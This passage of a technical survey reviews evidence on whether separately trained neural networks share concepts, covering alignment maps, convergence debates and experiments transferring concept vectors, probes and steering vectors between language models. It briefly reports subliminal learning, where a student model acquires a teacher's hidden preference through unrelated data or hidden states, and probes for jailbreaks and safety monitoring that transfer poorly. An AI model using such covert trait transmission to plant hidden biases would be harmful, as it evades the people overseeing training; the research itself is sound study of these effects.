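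Concepts still influence what the student learns. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, another trait, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in 30 by chance. Every student started from the same weights as its teacher, so these results do not show that concepts can pass between independently trained networks.

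The same caution applies to a result about hidden states. Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to match just two to five randomly chosen numbers, out of 3,584, in the hidden state of a teacher model that favored cats. The students then named cats in 50–63% of answers, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. Teacher and student already used the same coordinates, so no alignment map was needed.

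The MNIST experiment is data-free in the first two senses, since the student trains on neither the teacher's original data nor other real images, but not in the other two. Kitkana and Arora's student, for instance, trained on 60,000 noise images and the teacher's ghost outputs for each. The examples had nothing to do with digits, yet the student learned a real skill from them because the two networks initially shared weights. This result gives little support to M2KT, because M2KT's student was a different and much smaller network than its teacher.

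## Whether separately trained networks hold the same concepts

M2KT depends on separately trained networks sharing concepts. The evidence on whether they do comes from theorems and from measurements that don't alter the networks. It can show that two networks arrange concepts similarly, but not that one could use a vector taken from the other.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose one layer produces the hidden state $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a table of weights $W$. For any invertible table $M$, an engineer could replace $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ without affecting the result:

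$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh.$$

Two networks can hold the same concepts in different coordinates. For example, a hidden state of (2, 1) and output weights of (1, 1) give an output of 2 + 1 = 3. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the hidden state to (−1, 2) and the weights to (−1, 1), and the output is still 1 + 2 = 3.

A network's design limits which changes to a hidden state the next layer's weights can cancel exactly. Many transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. The weights can still cancel rotations and reflections, because these preserve length, but they generally can't cancel stretches.

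One way to avoid the problem is to define concepts by their effect on the output. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, treat a combination of inputs as a concept if it has an effect that its parts lack. "Green hand", meaning a beginner, is one example. If $v$ is the network's score with some words masked, the effect of the pair is

$$v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

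Researchers have found that networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar combinations. But these combinations are not directions in hidden states, so the finding provides little evidence about whether concept vectors can be transferred between networks.

### What matching behaviour guarantees

Identifiability theory concerns how far a network's outputs determine what is inside it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a result about the last hidden state, which the output table $W$ turns into logits. They assume that:

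- networks A and B have last hidden states of the same length $d$ and the same list of possible answers;
- they give equal logits on every input in some set, so $W_A h_A(x) = W_B h_B(x)$;
- the hidden states for those inputs span all $d$ dimensions;
- both output tables have rank $d$, so neither ignores any direction.

Then there is exactly one invertible table $G$ for which $h_B(x) = G\,h_A(x)$ on all those inputs. The proof is short. Because $W_B$ has rank $d$, it has a left inverse $W_B^{+}$, and multiplying both sides of the equation by it gives

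$$h_B(x) = W_B^{+} W_A\, h_A(x).$$

If the output layer adds a constant to each logit, the hidden states may also differ by a fixed shift. A similar result holds under slightly stronger conditions when only the probabilities match.

Whitening the hidden states turns the map $G$ between them into a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening rescales hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariances of the two sets of hidden states, the map between the centred and whitened versions is $R = \Sigma_B^{-1/2} G\, \Sigma_A^{1/2}$. Since $\Sigma_B = G \Sigma_A G^\top$, we get $RR^\top = I$, which is the definition of a rotation or reflection.

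Real networks match only approximately. If the squared difference between their logits averages at most $\varepsilon^2$, then the squared distance between $h_B(x)$ and $W_B^{+} W_A h_A(x)$ averages at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $W_B$, which measures how strongly the logits respond to the direction in $h_B$ that affects them least. With a typical logit error of 0.1, the bound on the typical distance is 0.2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 10 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. Networks with similar outputs may therefore still differ substantially along directions that barely affect those outputs.

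The theorem covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor leave the question open for earlier layers. The theorem also offers little support for using one network to teach another. If the teacher can add and the student can't, their outputs differ on sums, so the assumption that the two networks behave alike fails for the knowledge an engineer would want to transfer.

### A shared space of detectable concepts

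Lee and Kondor also give a construction that works for hidden states of different lengths. It uses linear probes, each of which scores a concept, such as toxicity, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The construction treats two hidden states in the same network as one point if every probe gives them the same score. If the probes for two networks can produce the same family of scores across all inputs, the resulting spaces both correspond exactly to a single abstract space, in which an input's position is given by its scores on all the concepts.

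Suppose a text scores 3 for toxicity and 1 for positive sentiment. Network A represents it as (3, 1, 7), and its probes read the first two numbers. Network B represents it as (2, 1), and its probes read their sum and difference. Both networks place the text at (3, 1) in the shared space, which omits the 7 because no probe reads it.

If the two families of scores match only roughly, the error is at most proportional to the mismatch, but it grows if the probes are nearly duplicates. The construction assumes that the networks share these concepts, so only an experiment can show whether they do.

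Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and converted them for use on Mistral-7B. They fitted the conversion by running the same unlabelled texts through both models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral, and the toxicity probe scored 0.976 and 0.926. The probe for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. On a network with random weights, these three probes scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

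The researchers also left some concepts out of the set of probes that defined the shared space. A probe for privacy violations scored 0.677 on Mistral when converted through that space, but 0.929 with a map between the full hidden states. The researchers prefer the restricted map for safety monitoring because its failures show which concepts the probes do not cover. The full map's success is better evidence of shared concepts, though, since the two models must have more in common than the chosen probes detect.

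### Fitting an alignment map

Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be tables with one row for each calibration example, containing its hidden state in each network. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that brings the first table closest to the second:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_A R - X_B \rVert^2.$$

Since $R$ does not change lengths, expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on it, and the task becomes to maximise $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X_A^\top X_B)$. The singular value decomposition writes $X_A^\top X_B$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal. The quantity to maximise is then $\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)$, with $Q = V^\top R^\top U$. No entry of an orthogonal table exceeds 1, so the maximum comes at $Q = I$, which gives

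$$R = UV^\top.$$

Ridge regression also allows stretching, and the two networks can have hidden states of different lengths. It minimises

$$\lVert X_A M - X_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large entries that would mostly fit noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X_A^\top (X_A M - X_B) + \lambda M = 0$, and therefore

$$M = (X_A^\top X_A + \lambda I)^{-1} X_A^\top X_B.$$

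Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A correspond to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in B. Here $X_A$ is the identity, so

$$R = X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the quarter turn from the M2KT example, and it sends a third vector, (1, 1), to (−1, 1). Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the same direction but shrinks the result to about (−0.91, 0.91). The third vector tests the map because it wasn't used to fit it. If B's own vector for the third concept is close to (−1, 1), the networks probably share some structure. If it is (1, 1), at right angles to the prediction, the map has failed.

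More flexible maps can exaggerate agreement even on new examples. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on artificial data with a true correlation of 0.1. The more restricted Procrustes method gave 0.093, while an unrestricted linear map gave 0.151.

Both methods need paired calibration data, because an engineer has to know which rows belong together. Without labels, the reflection $(x, y) \to (-x, y)$ could also match the two points in A to those in B. It would fit the points perfectly but swap the concepts "sum" and "product".

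Some methods try to infer the pairing from the overall arrangement of the points. In 2025 Schnaus and colleagues matched images with text without being given any pairs. Jha and colleagues translated between text-embedding models by requiring, among other things, that a vector translated to the other model and back return to where it started. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that such results come from restricted settings, such as image collections with 100 classes, and do not scale to realistic data. Their example concerns images and text, so the objection has less force against translation between two text models. Both kinds of matching still require the engineer to run many examples through both networks.

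### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their hidden states converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Their main test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia.

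They measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items whose hidden states are closest to it in network A, and $N_B(i)$ the same for B. The score is the average of

$$\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$, a photograph and its caption that share three neighbours score 0.3. The average by chance would be about 0.01.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the items at once. After subtracting the average hidden state, let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be the tables of inner products between every two items in each network. Then

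$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\lVert K_A \rVert\, \lVert K_B \rVert}.$$

Both measures need paired items but no alignment map. Rotating a network's representation leaves the scores unchanged, but stretching it can alter them. For example, if three items lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first, but tripling the first coordinate makes the third nearest. Two networks with identical outputs could therefore get a low score, so a low score alone does not prove that they hold different concepts.

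### Directions from one concept to another

Shang and colleagues instead compared displacements, the vectors that lead from one concept to another. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, reduced each model's hidden states to 500 dimensions and whitened them. For each pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes map on 10,000 matched items and tested it on another 10,000. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned vectors for item $i$, the agreement on displacements is

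$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j),$$

and the pointwise agreement is $\cos(a_i, b_i)$.

| | Two language models | Two vision models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacements between concepts | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Pointwise, concepts | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Displacements between single examples | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Pointwise, single examples | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

After a single rotation, the direction from "cat" to "dog" in one language model tends to be nearly parallel to the same direction in another. Agreement was lower for single examples than for averages of many examples of a concept, probably because averaging removes details such as background and wording.

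The low pointwise scores may come largely from a constant offset between the models, which an engineer could subtract. Shang and colleagues fitted the map to centred data, then added each model's average back before computing these scores. Suppose a concept lies at (1, 0) relative to each model's average, and the averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Adding them back gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6 even though the displacements from the averages are identical.

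A third measure, $\cos(a_i - b_i,\, a_j - b_j)$, compares the offset between the two models on one item with their offset on another. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 even for untrained networks, so a high value is not evidence of shared concepts. Agreement on displacements was near zero for untrained networks, which suggests that training produces it.

The exact numbers depend on the method. Using 20 dimensions instead of 500 raised agreement on displacements between single examples from 0.45 to 0.69 for vision models and from 0.73 to 0.84 for language models. The researchers divided the concepts at random, so many test concepts were probably closely related to ones used to fit the map. A group of concepts unrelated to those would be a harder test.

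Shared training data could explain some of the agreement, since many language models learn from the same websites. It is a less likely explanation for agreement between image and text models, although web captions and articles describe many of the same things. A Llama language model agreed about as well with DINO, a vision model trained without captions (0.306), as with CLIP, which was trained to match images with text (0.311).

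Models that differ in ability can also agree. Agreement on single examples was 0.61 between Llama 3 8B and Bloomz 560M, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters. This is encouraging for transfer from a large teacher to a small student.

However, Shang and colleagues also divided the hidden states into a shared part, which a rotation can align, and a private part, which it can't. They interpret the private part as abilities specific to each model. If they are right, an alignment map may work worst for the knowledge that a student lacks. To add DINO's abilities to CLIP, they trained extra modules on a large set of captioned images instead of relying on a rotation.

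### How context moves a concept

A concept vector is usually an average over many contexts, but a word's hidden state depends on the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how this state changes with the prompt in 23 language models. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and five others about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations and general knowledge. The shift of a word $w$ is its hidden state in one of the five other prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral one.

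Context moved different words in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Adding the same vector to every concept would therefore miss much of what context does. The more concrete a word was, the less it deviated from the average direction.

The pattern of movement was partly the same across models. To predict the shift $\phi_B(w)$ of a new word in model B, Hu and colleagues took a weighted average of the known shifts of other words in B. The weights came from model A:

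$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_A(w, w_j)\, \phi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w, w_j)|},$$

where $s_A$ is the cosine similarity between two words' shifts in A. If "violin" moves much like "cello" in A, for example, the prediction for "violin" in B relies heavily on how "cello" moves there. Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights, which did no better than chance.

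The models also represented the concepts themselves similarly, with CKA above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs. Randomly reassigning words to contexts greatly reduced this similarity, so word frequency and position alone cannot explain it. The more similar a model was to the largest Qwen model in how context shifts words, the higher it tended to score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.78). This similarity was not significantly correlated with model size (0.31). Better training data could explain both the similarity and the test scores. Some of the models were also related by training, since Mistral made its three Ministral models by shrinking and distilling a larger one.

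### The dispute over convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more alike by chance. With $n$ items and random hidden states of $d$ numbers, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers, two unrelated networks would score about 0.8. The effect is smaller for real hidden states because they vary in fewer directions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so their best score can be higher by chance.

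To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions 200 times and recalculated the best match each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

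Koepke and colleagues also question the evidence from nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 items, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model may find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between images and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

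They also tested whether newer language models continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models. The trend did not continue when they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests. The old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well models predict text.

Both criticisms have replies. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues, by comparing local neighbours with global distances, changed both the scale of the comparison and whether distances counted. Its own global measure ignores distances and uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The overlap between models' trees generally rose with model size even after calibration, but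 it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the measure is less global than it seems.

Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a trend. For the first Llama models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. It did not reverse the trend when they compared the middle or last layers instead, so they consider global convergence an open question. They attribute the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to scale, since ten neighbours in a larger collection lie within a shorter distance. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view that image and text models differ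 in the details.

Some critics object to interpreting similar hidden states as shared concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the similarity could reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

Most of the dispute concerns images and text, and the case for shared concepts is stronger between language models. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same class, the models largely agreed on which captions were more alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A model's design may still matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three models that read text only from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. Comparing the models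 by mutual neighbours showed no such difference.

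## Putting one model's concept vectors inside another

To test whether one model can use another's concept vectors, researchers take a hidden state or concept vector from the sender model and convert it with an alignment map. While the receiver model is running, they use the converted vector to steer it or to replace one of its hidden states (patching). The weights of both models stay fixed. If the receiver's output changes as predicted, and random vectors don't have the same effect, its later layers must be able to use the converted vector, which a similarity score cannot establish.

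### When a good match fails

In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) found a map that matched tokens between two models almost perfectly but was nearly useless in practice. A language model starts by looking up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token in its input. The researchers replaced Gemma-3-4B's embeddings with converted ones from Qwen3-4B for all 82,663 tokens that the two models share. They fitted each map on 80% of these tokens and, on the rest, measured how often the converted vector was closest to Gemma's own vector for the same token. They then tested the modified Gemma on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing scores 50%.

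| Embeddings in Gemma | Held-out tokens matched | PIQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | – | 78.7% |
| Qwen's, with an unrestricted linear map | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen's, with a rotation | 97.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen's, unconverted | 0.02% | 49.4% |

The researchers rescaled all of Qwen's vectors to the typical length of Gemma's, so vector length does not explain the difference between the maps. However, replacing about a third of a model's vocabulary at once is a harsh test, and rotations have worked much better on hidden states from deeper layers.

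### Plato's Key

The largest test of this kind on factual recall is *Plato's Key*, by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. It relies on the finding that language models recall facts somewhat like a computer looking up an entry in a table. When a model reads "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a hidden state at "Germany" that identifies the country. This state acts as a key that later layers use to retrieve the value, "Berlin", from the weights.

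The researchers took the sender's key for "France", converted it and put it in place of the receiver's key for "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the receiver then answered "Paris". If $z_A$ is the sender's key, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average keys in the two models, the converted key is

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + sR\,(z_A - \mu_A).$$

Here $R$ is the orthogonal Procrustes rotation, and $s$ is a single number that rescales the sender's displacements so that the overall spread of its keys matches the receiver's. Suppose the sender's average key is (1, 1) and its key for "France" is (3, 1), a displacement of (2, 0). If $R$ is a counterclockwise quarter turn and $s$ is 0.5, the displacement becomes (0, 1). If the receiver's average key is (5, 5), the converted key is (5, 6).

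The experiment used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 sender-receiver pairs. Its 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, the team used only facts that both models could recall, and fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of them. They used a second group of facts to choose the layers and a third, about different subjects, for the test.

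The median transfer accuracy was 41% (range 34% to 46%). Putting the receiver's own "France" key in the same place gave 55%, so the converted keys worked about three-quarters as well as native ones. Random and shuffled rotations reached at most 2.2%. Transfer also worked between model families, and the best pair was GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B. Transfer within the Qwen2.5 family, from the 14B model to the 7B, reached only 37%.

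More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression and a small trained neural network were each significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. When the researchers rescaled the output of the ridge regression, it was better in four pairs and worse in three. Much of its disadvantage therefore probably came from its tendency to shrink the keys.

Rotating a key from model A to B and then from B to C retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating it directly from A to C. Twelve models might therefore need only 11 maps, each to a common reference model, instead of 66, one for each pair. The team also reduced each model's keys to 256 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. This retained a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, so a fairly small part of the hidden state carries much of the information required for the transfer.

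The main limit is that the swap only indicates which country to look up, which the sender could also have done by sending the word "France". The receiver's own weights supply "Paris", and the test excluded facts that the receiver could not recall. If a receiver had never learned the capital of Bhutan, even a perfect vector for Bhutan would not retrieve it.

### Facts the receiver stored but could not recall

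Converted keys recovered 18% of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that a model stores but fails to recall. Control methods recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). This suggests that a model can fail to answer a question because it lacks a good key, even though its weights contain the answer. Another model could then supply a key without any retraining.

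However, the sender's hidden state might contain part of the answer as well as the key. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) shows this problem in a test using questions about text in images. While a model answered a question in another language, the researchers patched in a hidden state from the English version of the same question. The model then gave the exact English answer in 4.1% to 25.5% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with at most 0.8% when the state came from a different English question. The correct answers may therefore have come from the patched state, so they do not prove that the model already held them.

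Random or shuffled rotations cannot rule this out for dark memories, because they would scramble an answer in the sender's state along with the key. A better control would use invented facts that appeared only in the sender's training data. If the receiver could answer questions about them after a swap, the hidden state must have carried the facts themselves.

### Models trained on separate languages

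In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) reduced the overlap in training data by using small models, each trained on a separate collection of text in a single language. They found at most 0.1% English in the non-English collections.

They fitted rotations on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, then used the same rotations to patch the English model's country vectors into five other models. For example, replacing the German model's vector for "Germany" with the English model's vector for "France" should make the German model more likely to answer "Paris". The probability of the answer for the patched-in country rose in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Patching in the receiving model's own vectors raised it in 76% to 98% of cases, and random vectors raised it in about 50%. Without the rotation, the English model's vectors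 did worse than random ones, so they were misleading in the wrong coordinates.

This is good evidence that models can develop compatible concepts without shared training text, but the test is easier than the one in *Plato's Key*. Any rise in the probability of the sender's answer counts as a success, even if the receiver's answer stays the same. The paper's abstract describes this as flipping the prediction, but the score doesn't show that. The researchers also chose the best layers for each language based on these same results, which probably raised the scores somewhat.

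### Jacobian-lens vectors

A concept vector usually records what a model's hidden states look like when a concept is present. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead compared vectors that describe how a change in the hidden state affects the output. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in each number of the hidden state changes each number in the last layer, and averaged the results over many texts. This gives a table $J_\ell$, the average Jacobian. If $u_t$ is the row of the output table that scores the word $t$, its Jacobian-lens vector is

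$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state changes the score for $t$ by about $v_t \cdot \delta$. For example, if the vector for "dog" is (0, 2), adding 1 to the second number in the hidden state raises the score for "dog" by 2, and changing the first number has no effect.

Murphy and Brostow compared the vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. For models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 near the last. The output tables alone scored 0.64, and randomising the layers between input and output gave 0.57, so the trained layers added to the similarity.

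The researchers fitted rotations on 6,000 words and steered the receivers with converted vectors for 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they compared how the converted vector and the receiver's own vector affected 2,499 other words. The rank correlation between these effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best unrestricted linear map gave 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of its correlation. These figures don't measure how strongly the converted vectors steer. Ordinary hidden states transferred slightly better, with a rotation giving a correlation of 0.81.

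The researchers also put vectors from language models into models that process images:

| Receiver | Words or names used to fit the rotation | Effect of the converted vector | Effect of the receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | 1,446 | Named the new object in 87% of tests | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator | 6,980 | Drew the new object in 55% of images | 89% |
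| 19 ImageNet classifiers trained without text | 582–588 | Raised the class's relative logit by 3.10 | 13.5 |

Researchers gave Qwen3-VL a picture of two dogs and, in one half of it, added the vector for a new object and subtracted the vector for "dog". In 92% of tests, the model reported the new object only in that half. On a plain grey image, vectors of this kind made the model name the new object only 26% of the time. The vector therefore acted partly on what the model saw, though it also made the model more likely to use the new word in general.

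The classifiers are the most surprising case, because they had learned only to sort pictures into numbered classes. Putting a language model's concept vector into a classifier raised the class's logit by 3.10, which makes the class about 20 times as likely relative to the others. This was 23% of the increase from the classifier's own vector. Transfer from classifier to language model reached 20%. An unrestricted linear map raised these figures to just 27% and 23%, so requiring the map to be a rotation limits the transfer only slightly. About two-thirds of the increase also appeared in related classes. Broad categories seem to transfer better than fine distinctions, as Koepke and colleagues found when they compared images with text.

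The match also seems to require an output with meaningful categories. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, did not align with language models in this way, even though its ordinary hidden states did.

### Steering and probing between small and large models

Earlier experiments mostly moved vectors between small and large models of the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used stitching, which runs the early layers of one model, converts the hidden state and feeds it into the later layers of another. They trained one map in each direction, so that a hidden state converted to the other model and back would stay close to the original.

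The same maps can convert single vectors. To make a model answer in another language, Chen and colleagues took 100 translated sentence pairs and subtracted the average hidden state on English text from the average on the other language. They then converted these vectors between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The transfer succeeded on average, but the results were at two extremes. For some languages the converted vector worked about as well as the receiver's own, and for others it had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following instructions about answer format also transferred less well.

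The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, to see what kinds of concept transfer. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the concepts that a small model lacks may be the hardest to transfer to it from a large one.

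Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steered the larger Gemma model with vectors from the smaller one. The vectors made it write about dogs, use capital letters or continue in French. On multiple-choice questions about the model's own behaviour, the effects of converted and native vectors were highly correlated for most tasks. The researchers cite another group that got mixed or negative results with linear maps. They did not settle whether vectors could transfer between model families, but later experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Murphy and Brostow confirmed that they could.

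In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) built a labelled collection of features from one Gemma model and used it to search and steer models from other families. Engineers can reuse these labels instead of labelling the features of every new model. They compared converted vectors with native ones in five layers of a Llama model, using ten concepts. They scored the vectors by how much steering raised the share of outputs about the concept, with 100 as the maximum.

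| Llama layer | Native vector | Converted vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 |

The gap averaged 5.6 points, but it was 10 to 14 points in the two layers where native steering worked best. An engineer who chose one of those layers would therefore lose more than the average.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

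A steering vector is a change to a hidden state, whereas a probe is a way of reading one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why this matters when converting them. Suppose the hidden states of models A and B are related by

$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\,h_A + b.$$

If an engineer adds $\delta$ to $h_A$, the matching change in B is $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. The constant $b$ cancels, because it is the same before and after the change. (Bello and colleagues' formula nevertheless adds the constant to each converted steering vector.)

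A probe $w$ must give the same score in B as it did in A. The engineer therefore has to express A's hidden state in terms of B's, using the map in the other direction:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top M_{B \to A}\,h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe for B is therefore $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. Suppose B's first number is twice A's and the second is the same, so (3, 1) in A becomes (6, 1) in B. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The converted probe gives 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4, the same score as in A. Converting the probe like a steering vector would give 2 × 6 + 1 = 13. The two rules agree for a rotation, because a rotation does not stretch anything.

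Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on truthfulness and sentiment in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing achieved by probes trained on the target model itself. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set beforehand. Detecting a concept in another model may be easier than using it to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found that a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters worked about as well on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a probe trained on the larger model.

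### The calibration data

The amount and type of data used to fit the maps varied greatly:

| Study | Calibration data |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recalled |
| Zhou and colleagues | About 4,000 pairs of translated sentences for each pair of languages |
| Murphy and Brostow | 582 to 6,980 words or class names, plus short texts or 1,000 images to calculate the vectors |
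| Chen and colleagues | General internet text |
| Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens of text for the base models |
| Puri and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled text sequences |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Neutral text without concept labels |
| Kielian and colleagues | About 66,000 shared tokens for Qwen and Gemma |

Kielian and colleagues' embedding transplant comes closest to using no examples of any kind, because it needed only the two models' stored embeddings and a list of matching tokens. The other methods ran inputs through the models, and most also needed examples or labels to find the concept vectors. Puri and colleagues' comparison with native steering, for instance, used 136 to 171 artificial texts for each concept. They could probably have used less data to fit the map, since 50,000 sequences preserved most of its quality.

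A map may also fail on inputs unlike the data it was fitted on. Kielian and colleagues trained a module that feeds speech into one language model, then tried to use a map to pass the module's output to a second model. This worked when they fitted the map on the speech module's own output. Maps fitted only on text or vocabulary produced no usable transcripts in 628,167 attempts.

### Whether the receiver gains knowledge

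If hidden states could pass on what a stronger model knows, stitching a large model's early layers to a small model's later ones might improve the small model. Chen and colleagues measured how well such combinations predict text. Lower losses are better:

| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Large model's states in the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 |
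| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 |

The small model became worse in all three cases. This is unsurprising, because the researchers trained each map to reproduce the hidden state that the receiver would have computed by itself. A perfect map would therefore leave the receiver's predictions unchanged. If the large model can name a book's author and the small one can't, the small model's hidden states contain no record of the author for the map to reproduce. M2KT's geometric loss has the same weakness. A rotation keeps the extra information, but there is no reason to expect the fit to put it where the receiver can use it.

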